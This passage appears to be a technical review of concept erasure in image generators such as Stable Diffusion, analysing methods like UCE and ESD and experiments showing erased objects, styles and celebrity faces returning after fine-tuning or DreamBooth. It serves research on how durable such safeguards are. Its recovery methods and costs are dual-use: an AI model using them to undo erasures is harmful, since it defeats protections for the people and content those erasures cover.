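UCE does destroy some information. In the example, the edited matrix W contains no record of (3, 0), and every output it can give is a multiple of (1.8, 1.6). Any original matrix with the same output for "barn" would have led to the same W, whatever its output for "windmill", so someone who had only W could not work out which original it came from.

The only unknown is W₀c, the old output for the erased word. The row (1, −0.75) depends only on the text vectors and the developer's lists, and v\* is the edited matrix's output for "windmill". W₀c consists of two numbers in the example and 320 in the larger matrix, and each matrix that UCE edits has its own W₀c.

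Those numbers are easiest to get from the unerased reference model, if it is public. Stable Diffusion 1.4 is, but anyone who has it can use it directly and has no need to repair an edited copy. Recovery is harder when the developer publishes only the edited version. Example pictures can then supply the information, because training on pictures of windmills pushes the matrices towards outputs that the later layers turn into windmills. A search can also supply it, if there is a way to tell when it has succeeded, such as a classifier. Closely related words that the developer left off the list may still give outputs near the old one, in which case part of the information is still in the model.

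### The route back through fine-tuning

Suppose someone has learned from pictures that the output for "windmill" should be (3, 0), and trains the edited matrix on that one fact. Ordinary training changes the matrix only in the direction of the windmill vector, because the training data contains no other input. The table shows the resulting matrix. Its distance from the original matrix is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between entries.

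| Matrix | Entries | Output for "windmill" | Output for "barn" | Distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3, 0 / 0, 2 | (3, 0) | (1.8, 1.6) | 0 |
| After the edit | 1.8, 0.9 / 1.6, 0.8 | (1.8, 1.6) | (1.8, 1.6) | 2.5 |
| Retrained on "windmill" only | 3, 0.9 / 0, 0.8 | (3, 0) | (2.52, 0.64) | 1.5 |
| Retrained on both words | 3, 0 / 0, 2 | (3, 0) | (1.8, 1.6) | 0 |

Training on "windmill" alone brings the windmill back completely, but it doesn't restore the original matrix, W₀. The output for "barn", which the edit had protected, is now wrong. Adding the correct output for "barn" to the training data fixes this and restores W₀. So a concept can return while the weights still differ from the originals, and a recovered model may be worse than the original at other things.

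Even the incomplete repair ends closer to the original matrix than the edited matrix was, at a distance of 1.5 compared with 2.5. More generally, fine-tuning a single matrix never increases its distance from the original if the training examples match the original's outputs exactly and the training steps are not too large. Each step reduces an error that the original matrix doesn't make, and because the problem is linear, no step can move the matrix further from the original.

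Training can also restore windmills without making the model worse at barns along the way. If we blend the edited and original matrices in any proportion, the output for "barn" stays at (1.8, 1.6), while the output for "windmill" moves steadily from its edited value to its original one as the share of the original matrix grows. In a large network, there might be a barrier, a stretch of weights between the erased model and the original where the model performs badly, but there is little reason to expect one when the edit aims to leave everything else working.

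An edit can be small because it takes few numbers to write down or because it moves the weights only a short way. The example is small only in the first sense. W₀ has a size of about 3.6, measured the same way as the distances in the table, so a change of 2.5 is large. In a matrix with 768 inputs, redirecting one word affects one direction among hundreds, and the change will usually be a much smaller part of the whole. Some methods make edits that are not small in either sense. The method in *Empty SPACE* produces a matrix with many zero entries, so it probably alters far more of the matrix than a rank-one update does.

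### Why trained erasures stay close to the original

Methods that fine-tune have no formula for the final weights, but many of them pursue the same two goals. Bui gives a basic version of the loss:

loss = ‖ε_θ(c_e) − ε\*(c_t)‖² + λ · ‖ε_θ(c_n) − ε\*(c_n)‖²

As before, ε_θ is the noise prediction of the model in training and ε\* is that of the original. The first term makes the prediction for the erased concept c_e match the original's prediction for a replacement c_t. The second penalises any change in the prediction for a neutral concept c_n, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. *Z-Erase* (2026), a method for newer transformer models, adjusts λ during training. If the model gets noticeably worse at what it should preserve, λ rises and preservation takes priority. Otherwise λ falls and the erasure becomes stronger. According to the paper, this procedure places a theoretical limit on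 how far the model's original capabilities can shift.

These penalties apply to the model's outputs, and weights can move without changing the outputs. In the two-by-two example, protecting the barn increases the edited matrix's distance from the original. The smallest change that redirects "windmill" gives the matrix (1.8, 0 / 1.6, 2), which is 2 away from the original, but it moves the barn's output to (1.08, 2.56). UCE has to move the matrix by 2.5 to keep the barn's output unchanged. A penalty keeps the matrix's effect the same for every direction that the preserved concepts use.

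The edited weights also stay close to the originals for simpler reasons. Training starts from the original weights and usually stops once the erasure works. Some versions, such as ESD-x, change only a few layers. Developers also prefer small changes because they tend to cause less damage. Zhang and colleagues recommend building the replacement from several safe concepts, partly because this generally makes the update smaller.

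An erased concept is easier to recover because it shares parts with concepts the model keeps. A church has walls, windows, a roof and often a tower, and the model draws these with at least some of the same weights it uses for houses and castles. A developer who wants to keep the houses has to keep most of what a church consists of. The erasure itself may depend on those parts. When Zhang erased "church", the replacement was "temple", so the edited model still had to draw large stone buildings whenever a user asked for a church. Someone who later trains the model on pictures of churches doesn't need to teach it stonework or daylight, only how the parts fit together and which word should produce them.

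Better preservation therefore probably makes recovery easier. Across the ten objects in the tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the double-projection method cut recognition of the erased object from 85.9 percent to 0.8 percent, while accuracy on the other nine fell by only 2.4 points, compared with 19.5 points for ESD. The double-projection result is better by ordinary standards, but it also means that the model kept nearly everything the test could measure except the link to one word. The test could not measure much of what a church shares with other buildings, because the other nine objects include a parachute, a fish and a French horn but no building. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research that found the side effects of erasure mostly among closely related concepts, so one would have to check those concepts too.

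*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* describes an experiment on a model with "church" erased. The researchers cut a photograph of a church into patches, shuffled them, and searched for starting noise from which the model would reproduce the jumbled picture. They then put the patches back in order. A classifier's score for "church" fell from 0.99 to about 0.0001, but the picture's similarity to the caption "church", as measured by CLIP, fell by only 10 percent. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model may have kept hidden traces of the concept. It is at least as likely that the model can reproduce patches of almost anything. No developer trains a model on jumbled churches, or trains it to avoid them, so reproducing one shows general drawing ability. That ability makes any building easier to learn, including one the model has never seen.

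### Where the two-by-two case stops being a guide

In the example, "windmill" always has the vector (1, 0). In Stable Diffusion, a word's vector depends on its position in the prompt and on the words around it, because the text encoder mixes them. According to Zhang, this is why even an update designed to leave other concepts unchanged disturbs them slightly. For the same reason, the erased word should receive slightly more correction in some prompts than in others.

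The example also has a single matrix and no softmax. A real edit changes keys as well as values, in many layers, and the softmax turns small differences between keys into uneven shares of attention. Half-restoring the matrix in the example gives an output halfway between barn and windmill, but a half-restored generator might draw a barn, a windmill or a blur. A fine-tuned erasure also need not have low rank. ESD may change millions of weights slightly, and we can't tell from the algebra of UCE whether a small adapter could reverse those changes.

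Deep networks may also hold the missing information in more than one place. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui made image classifiers unlearn particular training examples, which lowered their accuracy on those examples to about 50 percent. Fine-tuning on only the remaining data raised it to nearly 100 percent. A network trained from scratch without those examples stayed at 50 percent, so the remaining data could not have supplied the missing information, and the unlearned networks must still have contained it. In the two-by-two case, retraining on "barn" alone would not undo the erasure, because the edited matrix already gives the correct output for "barn" and would not change.

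Siddiqui also found that the distance between the weights of the original and unlearned networks, and whether blends of the two still work well, predict how well a network resists relearning. This supports the idea that an erasure is easier to undo when the weights stay close to the original, although the experiments erased individual examples from classifiers rather than concepts from image generators.

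The distance between the edited and original weights is an imperfect guide to how easily an erasure can be undone. Cheng and Amiri (2026) studied paths through the space of weights along which models keep working well, in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*. They report that models in the same low-error region can differ substantially on measures of privacy, and that a model's behaviour does not change in proportion to how far its weights have moved from the original to the unlearned version. Their results also suggest that most approximate unlearning methods work differently inside the network from retraining without the data. Two edited models could therefore be equally far from the original but need very different amounts of training to draw an erased object, such as a windmill, again.

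## What recovery experiments have found

The surest way to learn how much training it takes to restore an erased concept is to train the erased model. Some researchers have chosen training they expected to restore the concept. Others trained erased models on different material, as an ordinary user might, and the erased concept still returned.

### Ten objects erased and brought back

Liu and Zhang erased ten objects from Stable Diffusion 1.4, including a church, a golf ball and a tench (a freshwater fish). They erased each object once with ESD, which trains the model to reverse its response to a word, and once with UCE, which uses a formula to redirect the word. They then tried to undo each erasure in two ways.

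One was DreamBooth, a common technique for personalising a model. Someone supplies a few pictures of their dog, for example, and fine-tuning ties those pictures to a rare new word. Liu and Zhang supplied pictures of the erased object instead. The other, "reversed ESD" in the table below, reverses ESD's training so that the model learns to respond more strongly to the erased word. Liu and Zhang kept both methods simple because they wanted to test the erasure, not build the strongest possible attack.

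The table gives the percentage of pictures in which ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, recognised the object.

| Object | Original model | After ESD | ESD, then reversed ESD | ESD, then DreamBooth | After UCE | UCE, then reversed ESD | UCE, then DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassette player | 6.75 | 0.00 | 9.75 | 5.00 | 0.00 | 2.75 | 9.00 |
| Chain saw | 77.25 | 0.00 | 78.25 | 54.25 | 0.00 | 43.00 | 98.50 |
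| Church | 77.00 | 4.75 | 74.50 | 40.50 | 25.00 | 76.00 | 78.50 |
| English springer | 89.25 | 0.00 | 89.75 | 82.25 | 1.50 | 53.00 | 75.50 |
| French horn | 99.75 | 0.00 | 100.00 | 76.50 | 2.50 | 99.25 | 81.00 |
| Garbage truck | 78.75 | 0.00 | 77.75 | 41.00 | 11.00 | 36.75 | 88.00 |
| Gas pump | 65.75 | 0.00 | 80.00 | 36.75 | 3.00 | 31.50 | 27.50 |
| Golf ball | 93.25 | 0.00 | 95.25 | 33.75 | 68.50 | 90.50 | 15.00 |
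| Parachute | 93.00 | 0.00 | 89.75 | 80.00 | 0.85 | 50.75 | 80.00 |
| Tench | 68.00 | 0.00 | 71.95 | 19.75 | 0.00 | 4.50 | 29.50 |
| Mean | 74.88 | 0.48 | 76.68 | 46.98 | 11.24 | 48.80 | 58.25 |

ESD lowered the mean from 74.88 percent to 0.48 percent, an almost perfect result by the usual test. Reversed ESD raised it to 76.68 percent, slightly above the original model, and DreamBooth raised it to 46.98 percent. UCE erased less thoroughly, leaving a mean of 11.24 percent, but its erasures were harder to reverse completely. Reversed ESD raised the mean to 48.80 percent, and DreamBooth raised it to 58.25 percent.

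Individual results vary a lot around the means. UCE never properly erased golf balls, which still appeared in 68.5 percent of the pictures, and DreamBooth then lowered the rate to 15 percent. Liu and Zhang don't explain this drop. DreamBooth also did fairly badly with golf balls under ESD, so the cause may be the training pictures or the new word rather than UCE. Excluding golf balls, UCE's mean after erasure is 4.9 percent, and the two recovery methods raise it to 44.2 and 63.1 percent.

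The cassette player results reveal little about recovery, because the classifier recognised a cassette player in only 6.75 percent of the original model's pictures, which left little to erase or recover. The original model drew the tench well, but UCE reduced its recognition rate to zero, and neither recovery method restored even half of the original rate. DreamBooth made the UCE model better at drawing chain saws than the original had been, so the training pictures must have done more than restore what UCE had erased.

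Liu and Zhang's paper contains some errors. The text gives 59.03 percent for reversed ESD under UCE, but the ten rows average 48.80. They also erased the styles of five painters and measured recovery by the CLIP similarity between each picture and a description of the style. Two of the averages for UCE don't match the rows above them. DreamBooth raised the score for Caravaggio under ESD to 0.971, compared with 0.226 for the original model. A picture and a matching caption usually score much lower than 0.971, so the measurement probably went wrong. The object results are more reliable. They cover two erasure methods, although Liu and Zhang claim six in the abstract of a revised version.

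These tests used one older model, but *Concept Score Relearning* (Tae, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that further training also restores erased concepts in FLUX, which has a newer architecture.

### What recovery costs

Liu and Zhang timed the recovery of the cassette player on a single RTX 4090, a consumer gaming graphics card. Over three runs each, DreamBooth took an average of 245 seconds and reversed ESD took 369.

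The cassette player was an odd choice because the original model rarely drew a recognisable one. The choice matters less because Liu and Zhang fixed the length of the training in advance, so it should take about as long for any other object. The seven minutes therefore measure the length of a run, not when the object came back. A French horn might have returned much sooner. The tench under UCE needed more training than this, or different training.

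Recovery with DreamBooth requires pictures of the object as well as computing time. Pictures of a church or a chain saw are free and easy to find, but getting pictures of a private person's face may be the hardest part of recovery.

It is less clear what outside knowledge reversed ESD needs, because the paper doesn't make clear which model supplies its training targets. The formula appears to use the original model, but the discussion of painting styles mentions signals inside the erased one. An ESD model's response to "church" points away from churches, so strengthening that response should move the model even further from them. The nearly complete recovery under ESD therefore suggests that the original model supplied the targets. However, if it had also supplied them under UCE, the tench should have recovered better than it did. The answer considerably affects how difficult recovery is,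 because a developer may publish only the erased model.

### Fine-tuning on something else

Most people who fine-tune an image model are not trying to defeat a safeguard. In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) asked whether ordinary fine-tuning could bring back an erased concept by accident.

George and colleagues again used Stable Diffusion 1.4, according to the supplement to *The Illusion of Unlearning*. For each erased concept, a language model listed ten others, from closely related to barely related. The list for golf balls ran from golf clubs, golf tees and driving ranges through tennis balls and frisbees to piano keyboards. The researchers made 50 pictures of each listed concept with Stable Diffusion 3 and fine-tuned the erased model on one concept after another. Where golf balls were likely to appear in the pictures, they told the generator to leave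 them out. They also ran a classifier over the pictures and discarded any in which it detected a golf ball.

They then used the fine-tuned model to generate 100 pictures from prompts such as "Golf ball in sand bunker". The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised a golf ball. The unedited model scored 98%.

| Erasure method | Before fine-tuning | After 4 concepts | After 7 concepts | After 10 concepts |
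|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 0 | 34 | 53 | 54 |
| SalUn | 0 | 35 | 53 | 46 |
| MACE | 0 | 11 | 15 | 15 |
| UCE | 1 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Receler | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| SPM | 29 | 65 | 63 | 53 |
| CA | 63 | 63 | 95 | 96 |

SalUn finds the weights that matter most for a concept and trains those. Receler adds small adapters and trains them against prompts that might bring the concept back. SPM and CA had not fully erased the golf ball, so their results mostly reflect weak erasure. Under ESD-u and SalUn, the golf ball went from absent to appearing in about half of the pictures. With 100 pictures per test, a rate near 50 percent could be off by ten points either way, so SalUn's drop from 53 to 46 percent could be chance.

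Other concepts gave a similar split. After all ten rounds, the model with dogs erased by ESD drew a recognisable dog in 100 percent of test pictures, up from 18 percent. The share of pictures that counted as Van Gogh rose from 8 to 44 percent under ESD-u and from 15 to 70 percent under SalUn. UCE kept dogs at 5 percent and Pikachu at 2 percent, but it did badly with styles, and 31 percent of its pictures already counted as Van Gogh before any fine-tuning. The share showing Brad Pitt also rose under UCE, from 4 to 24 percent.

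George and colleagues count a concept as revived when the classifier recognises it in at least 30 percent of the pictures and the CLIP similarity between picture and prompt comes within 0.02 of the original model's. The raw recognition percentages are a better guide, because this rule sometimes gives strange results. One method raised recognition of Angelina Jolie from 34 to 61 percent, but the supplement lists this as no revival because the CLIP score stayed slightly too low.

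According to the abstract, concepts revive even when the fine-tuning is unrelated to them. The golf ball is a poor example of this. The supplement describes the training order inconsistently, as increasing similarity in one place and increasing distance in another. The order of the published list suggests that the nearest concepts came first. If so, the model had been fine-tuned on little except golf clubs, golf tees, driving ranges and miniature golf when the golf ball returned under ESD-u, and these are all related to it. A classifier can also miss a small white ball in the grass, and a few misses in 200 pictures might partly explain the result.

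*Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Aladawi, Alam and Karray, 2026) repeated the test as a baseline for a defence, and did put the nearest concepts first. With ESD-u, golf balls returned after 50 pictures, sooner than George and colleagues had found, and Van Gogh's style returned at the sixth of ten stages. Receler again resisted recovery of both. With ESD-x, Van Gogh's style stayed below the threshold throughout, but golf balls returned at the fourth stage.

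The two groups disagree most about UCE. Aladawi and colleagues found golf balls in about 80 percent of the pictures before any fine-tuning, and Liu and Zhang found 68.5 percent, whereas George and colleagues found 1 percent. One possible reason is that George and colleagues used "outdoor activity" as the replacement concept. Another is the flaw that Zhang found in the released code. Results for UCE therefore depend partly on the choice of replacement concept and on the code used.

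### A larger test with celebrities and objects

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, ran a broader version of the experiment, with seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1. They call the accidental return of an erased concept "concept resurgence". In one task they erased 100 celebrities at once, then fine-tuned the model on other celebrities. In another they erased cars, ships and birds together and fine-tuned on other objects. In a third they erased Iron Man. They chose the fine-tuning material at random within each category, rather than for its ability to revive erased concepts, and kept the erased celebrities out of it.

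The table gives the results for Stable Diffusion 1.4, as the percentage of pictures that showed the erased concept before and after fine-tuning.

| Erasure method | Celebrities | Three objects | Iron Man |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 0.0 → 10.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0.0 → 35.5 | 0.0 → 10.0 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 → 69.3 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 0.0 → 36.7 |
| SHS | 7.5 → 89.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 | 0.0 → 13.3 |
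| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 0.0 → 10.0 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 10.0 → 26.7 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |

The clearest cases of fine-tuning restoring erased concepts are EraseDiff on objects and ESD on celebrities. EraseDiff had removed cars, ships and birds from nearly every picture, and fine-tuning on other objects brought them back in 99.5 percent of pictures. Some of the other high figures are weaker evidence because the erasure had mostly failed before fine-tuning. SalUn had left the objects in 83 percent of pictures, and SDD had left the celebrities in 56 percent.

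Suriyakumar and colleagues report a modest return of erased concepts for MACE in all their tasks, but the rate at which it generated erased objects fell slightly after fine-tuning. The Iron Man results are also weaker than the general description suggests. Three of the methods reached only 10 percent, and MACE's rise from 10 to 27 percent is within the stated margins of error. A fourth task, on violence and other unsafe content, is hard to interpret because several methods had barely suppressed such content. Before fine-tuning, for example, the classifier still flagged 65 percent of UCE's images.

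Even so, this is stronger evidence of accidental recovery than the golf ball experiment. The random photographs of other celebrities included none of the erased one, and nobody arranged them by similarity. But they were still photographs of famous people, so the test doesn't show what a week of training on unrelated images, such as kitchen tiles, would do.

The experiments also produced a failure that Suriyakumar and colleagues call incidental resurgence, in which the fine-tuned model draws an erased concept in response to a prompt for something that was never erased. In one example, a prompt for an airplane produced a car. Models edited with ESD, SDD, MACE and UCE each did this in at least one of the object tasks, while those edited with SalUn, SHS and EraseDiff did not. UCE models hardly ever drew the erased object when prompted with its name but could still draw it when prompted for something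 else, so a test that uses only the erased word would miss the failure.

### What made recovery more likely

Recovery depended most on the erasure method. In both studies, concepts erased with ESD came back readily, while named objects erased with UCE mostly stayed erased. Liu and Zhang restored objects erased with UCE to 58 percent, but they used DreamBooth to train on pictures of those objects, which the tests of accidental recovery didn't include. UCE overwrites the model's old output for a word, and pictures of other things usually don't contain the information needed to restore it.

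ESD is different because it also disturbs concepts that the developer wanted to keep. The two-by-two matrix used earlier to explain UCE can show why this matters. Take a cruder edit that redirects "windmill" but does not protect "barn", so that both outputs change. Now a user who cares only about barns trains the matrix until "barn" gives its original output again:

| Matrix | Entries | Output for "windmill" | Output for "barn" |
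|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3, 0 / 0, 2 | (3, 0) | (1.8, 1.6) |
| After the cruder edit | 1.8, 0 / 1.6, 2 | (1.8, 1.6) | (1.08, 2.56) |
| Retrained on "barn" only | 2.232, 0.576 / 1.024, 1.232 | (2.232, 1.024) | (1.8, 1.6) |

Repairing the output for "barn" has also moved the output for "windmill" 36 percent of the way back to its original value, though the training never involved a windmill. The two words' text vectors have an overlap of 0.6 here, and the fraction recovered is the square of that overlap, 0.36. After UCE's own edit, which protects "barn", the same training would change nothing.

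A real network is much more complicated, but this gives a plausible reason for the pattern in the experiments. ESD's loss does nothing to protect other concepts, and tests by Zhang and colleagues showed how badly erasure damages them. Fine-tuning on other objects repairs that damage and also partly restores the erased object. If this is right, accidental recovery should be strongest when the fine-tuning pictures resemble the erased concept and when the erasure did a lot of damage to other concepts.

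Suriyakumar and colleagues found that when they erased more objects at once with ESD, more of the erased content returned after fine-tuning. This is consistent with fine-tuning restoring content by repairing the damage from erasure, since each additional erasure presumably did more damage. But the number of erased concepts made no noticeable difference for the other six methods, even though some of them, like ESD, train the model.

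Recovery also depended on which weights were trained. After erasing with UCE, Suriyakumar and colleagues saw no recovery when they fine-tuned with a low-rank adapter. They saw a little when they fine-tuned all the weights, and about as much when they fine-tuned only the cross-attention layers, which UCE edits. For ESD, they compared erasures that trained different parts of the network. Training the cross-attention layers mattered most for limiting recovery, and adding all the other weights helped only slightly.

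Aladawi and colleagues instead argue that ESD-u is fragile because it changes the same weights as ordinary fine-tuning, whereas ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers and so takes longer to undo. This fits their results for Van Gogh but is harder to reconcile with the celebrity results in *Unstable Unlearning*, where the erasures worked mainly through cross-attention and the celebrities erased with ESD still came back to 95 percent. The concept being erased may matter more than which layers are changed. Aladawi and colleagues suggest that a style is spread over more of the network than an object is, so it takes longer to return, but they can't test this with only one style and one object.

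Suriyakumar and colleagues found that erased concepts still came back with smaller fine-tuning datasets and shorter training. After they erased ten celebrities with MACE, a very short run on 250 pictures was enough for recovery. A small business teaching a model its house style could easily do more training than that.

### A proof that recovery is inevitable

Suriyakumar and colleagues also argue mathematically that some recovery is unavoidable. They study a very simple generator, which estimates the noise in a picture by multiplying the picture by a single matrix W. Erasing a concept means setting W to zero in the directions that carry it. They show that fine-tuning pushes W away from zero in those directions whenever the new training overlaps with them at all, and that the push has the greatest effect where the new pictures vary least.

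The mathematics describes how the weights change, but it doesn't show that the concept comes back. For a single erased direction, at the step where a_t = 0.5, the model's noise estimate is w · x_t, and erasure has set w to 0. If the new pictures contain nothing in this direction, the model's input there is pure noise scaled by √0.5, or about 0.71, so the best value of w is 1/0.71, or about 1.41. Fine-tuning therefore moves w from 0 towards 1.41, and the measure in the proof counts this as resurgence even though the new pictures contain nothing in that direction.

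But a model with w = 1.41 removes everything in that direction as noise, so it would draw less of the concept than before. The "erased" model with w = 0 removed no noise there, so whatever was in that direction at the start stayed in the picture. In this case, the effect on the pictures is the opposite of what the proof implies. Suriyakumar and colleagues say that their analysis covers only linear models and may not extend to real ones. Their experiments don't depend on it, and the rates they measured are the better reason to take accidental recovery seriously.

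### Deletions that undo earlier deletions

A developer can bring back erased material even without fine-tuning the model for a new purpose. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning*, studied successive requests to delete individual training images rather than concepts. They deleted up to 300 images in sequence from a model trained on photographs of celebrities' faces, then checked whether the early deletions had lasted.

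Forgotten images often returned as the model went on to delete others. Kim and colleagues counted an image as forgotten when the model's attempt to reproduce it scored below 0.7 on a standard measure of copying. With a version of EraseDiff for single images, 12 percent of the forgotten images had returned after 50 deletions and 54 percent after 300. With SISS, the most stable of the five existing methods after 300 deletions, 8 percent had returned. Nobody had shown the model the deleted images again. Each deletion also uses pictures that the model should keep, so this resembles Siddiqui's finding that classifiers could relearn forgotten examples from the remaining data alone.

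Kim and colleagues could predict, somewhat better than chance, which deleted images would return. Right after a deletion, they searched for slightly altered copies of the deleted image that the model could still denoise easily. If the search found a copy that was much easier to denoise than the image itself, the image was more likely to return during the next 30 deletions. Given one image that returned and one that did not, a score based on this difference ranked them correctly 67 to 75 percent of the time, depending on the method. All of these images had passed the test for forgetting when they were deleted.

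## What recovery proves and what it leaves undecided

Most recovery experiments support the same argument about what an erasure leaves behind:

1. The concept returns after a small amount of training.
2. So little training could not have taught the concept to a model that lacked it.
3. Therefore the concept was still in the weights.

Liu and Zhang conclude that erased objects and styles had stayed in the model because a few minutes of fine-tuning brought them back. Experiments have established such quick recovery well for many methods and concepts. The inference that the model had retained the content is much less certain, because papers on image generators usually assume it without testing it.

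For some edits, the argument from recovery is unnecessary. UCE leaves most of the U-Net's weights unchanged, as anyone can confirm by comparing the original and edited files, so those weights can still contribute whatever they did before to drawing a church. The argument matters more for methods such as ESD-u, which change much of the network by training, because comparing the files then shows only that many weights changed.

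### When the test supplies the pictures

People use DreamBooth to teach a model things that weren't in its training data, such as their own dog. If the same procedure makes a model draw churches after that concept was erased, the model may have learned churches from the photographs used in the procedure.

Liu and Zhang call this conflict the "Personalization–Erasure Paradox". Erasure aims to remove a model's ability to generate a concept, while personalisation can restore it, even in a model that has supposedly lost it. They present this as a tension between two lines of research, but it also damages their own argument. If personalisation can add almost any concept, it will also work on a model that has lost the concept completely, so its success doesn't show whether the erasure was complete. They report that some styles scored higher after DreamBooth than in the original model, and attribute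 the surplus to the example pictures. Those scores are doubtful, but if the pictures explain the surplus, they may also explain much of the rest of the recovery.

The short training doesn't settle the matter, because ten photographs of 512 by 512 pixels contain nearly eight million colour values, and even a small adapter can store millions of numbers. A short run can't teach perspective, daylight and stonework from scratch, but an erased model can already render them.

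In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model must have seen art before it can learn a style from a few examples. They trained a generator on about nine million captioned photographs, after filtering out pictures that seemed to contain art. The design followed Stable Diffusion 1.4, but they trained the autoencoder and the U-Net from scratch. They replaced the CLIP text encoder with BERT, which was trained only on text, because CLIP was trained on pictures too and might carry visual knowledge of art. Then they trained a low-rank adapter for each of 17 artists, using 9 to 50 paintings per artist, about 22 on average.

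The photograph-only model learned the styles. In a user study, 76.2 percent of participants preferred the style of its pictures to that of pictures Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced from the artist's name. A more informative comparison gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 its own adapter, and participants judged the two models about equal. Ren and colleagues estimate that Stable Diffusion's training data contained more than 191 million pictures with artwork in them, but this earlier exposure made little visible difference once a model had a couple of dozen paintings to learn from. So if someone fine-tunes an erased model on Van Gogh's paintings and it then produces his style, that is very weak evidence that the style had stayed in the weights.

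The filtering missed some art. Ren and colleagues checked 10,000 of the remaining pictures and found no paintings but about 70 other works, mostly sculptures, logos and installation art. At that rate the full set would hold about 65,000 such works, and it could also hold a couple of thousand paintings even though the sample had none. These numbers are tiny next to 191 million, though, and a few stray paintings are unlikely to have taught the model 17 styles. A bigger limitation is that the experiment covered only styles. An object with an unusual shape may be harder to teach, and DreamBooth did restore the tench poorly.

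In one of their results, however, earlier exposure to art helped a great deal when there was no training. StyleAligned transfers a style into new pictures without training the model. On a measure of style similarity, it scored 0.47 with Stable Diffusion and only 0.22 with the photograph-only model. Training on a few paintings hid most of that advantage.

It would help to check whether the recovered model can draw more than its new training pictures show. In the experiments on image classifiers, Siddiqui retrained networks on some of the forgotten examples and measured accuracy on the others. A generator could similarly be trained on English village churches and tested to see whether it also draws onion domes. Liu and Zhang say that DreamBooth produced more varied pictures than reversed ESD, but they don't compare those pictures with the training photographs. Variety alone proves little, since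 a model that is good at buildings can vary a church it has only just learned.

### When the original model supplies the answers

A recovery test can also bring the concept in from outside without photographs. The tester runs the unerased reference model, records its predictions for "church", and trains the erased model to match them. Those predictions contain information about churches, so even a network with random weights could learn to draw churches this way, given enough time. Tae and colleagues take their training signal from the unerased model, so the recovery they report may be partly copying.

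It is unclear whether this objection applies to Liu and Zhang. Their reversed ESD trains the model towards this target, in slightly simplified notation:

target = ε_θ(x_t, c\*, t) + γ · [ε_θ(x_t, c, t) − ε_θ(x_t, t)]

Here c is the erased concept, such as a church, c\* is a broader one, such as a building, and γ sets how strongly the target points towards the erased concept. The meaning of θ is unclear. In this part of the paper, θ′ is the erased model and θ″ is the model after retraining, which suggests that θ is the original. But in Proposition 1, θ is the erased model and θ′ is a slightly altered version of it. Neither the notation nor the paper's remark about signals within the erased models settles which model supplies the target.

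The experiment proves different things depending on which model supplied the training target. If the erased model supplied its own, no photograph or outside model brought the concept in, so the training could only have strengthened something already there, which would be strong evidence of residue. If the original model supplied the target, the experiment shows that training can copy the concept of a church from one model into another fairly quickly, which is less surprising.

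For models erased with ESD, the original model probably supplied it, since their own response to "church" points away from churches. This is only an inference, and the paper would be clearer if it named the model.

### Training on other things

Accidental recovery is the strongest evidence that an edited model still holds traces of a removed concept, such as a church. In this case, the fine-tuning images never show a church, and no model that can draw one supplies the training targets. If the edited model draws a church afterwards, it can't have learned to do so from the images or copied another model, so the church must have come from what it already held. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) states the standard behind this inference. Harmless fine-tuning should not recover the target in a model retrained without the target data, but it tends to do so in an unlearned model.

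The celebrity experiments are the best evidence that erased knowledge remains in the model. When Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned an ESD model on photographs of other famous people, its success rate at drawing the erased celebrities rose from 14 to 95 percent. A photograph of one actor contains almost no information about another's face. An image counted as a success only if the detector identified the right person, so a plausible stranger would have failed.

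The evidence is less clear for objects, because training on one object can teach a model a good deal about another. Suriyakumar and colleagues erased cars, a class from a standard set of ten that also contains trucks. A model that had never seen a car might, after training on trucks, draw something that a classifier accepts as a car. The same could happen with golf balls after training on golf clubs and driving ranges. Ruling this out would require knowing how often a model that never learned the concept passes the same test.

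Even with faces, another route may be CLIP's vector for a celebrity's name, which may already carry some information about the person's looks for the same reason that Ren and colleagues avoided CLIP. A U-Net that has learned to turn names into faces could perhaps turn an unfamiliar name into a rough likeness, but rough likenesses seem very unlikely to pass a detector 95 percent of the time.

Suriyakumar and colleagues' proof that some resurgence is inevitable complicates this evidence, because it applies even when nothing of the concept is left in the weights. If the proof held for real generators, a model that never saw the concept would show the same effect, and accidental recovery would no longer be evidence that traces of the concept remained. But the proof is about weights rather than pictures, so it doesn't undermine the celebrity results.

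Training on unrelated pictures can show that a concept is still in the weights, but it can't show that the concept is gone. Aladawi and colleagues saw no return of Van Gogh under ESD-x, yet they argue that ESD-x breaks the link between text and picture while leaving the visual knowledge in the convolutional layers. Training on unrelated pictures may not repair that link.

### The never-trained control

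Testing the second step of the argument directly requires a control, a comparable model that never saw the concept in training. The tester trains the control and the erased model on the same pictures and prompts, with the same training signal, and records how much training each needs to draw the concept at a stated level.

Suppose the control needs 2,000 training steps before it draws a recognisable windmill in 80 percent of its pictures, and the erased model needs 200. Starting from the erased weights saves 1 − 200/2,000, or 90 percent, of the training, so most of the ability survived the erasure. If both models need 2,000 steps, the erased model has no head start, and its recovery does not show whether any residue remains. A tester also has to measure progress during training. In the first case, both models might draw good windmills after 2,000 steps, and the final pictures alone would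 not reveal the erased model's head start. Liu and Zhang fixed the length of their training in advance, so their final scores could have hidden such a gap even if they had included a control.

Comparing the erased model with the control addresses both objections, because both models train on the same photographs and receive the same answers from the reference model. Only the extent to which the erased model learns faster than the control counts as residue. The two models must be comparable, though. A control that generates poor images in general will learn windmills slowly for that reason, which makes the residue look larger than it is. Damage from the erasure can also slow the erased model's learning and hide residue.

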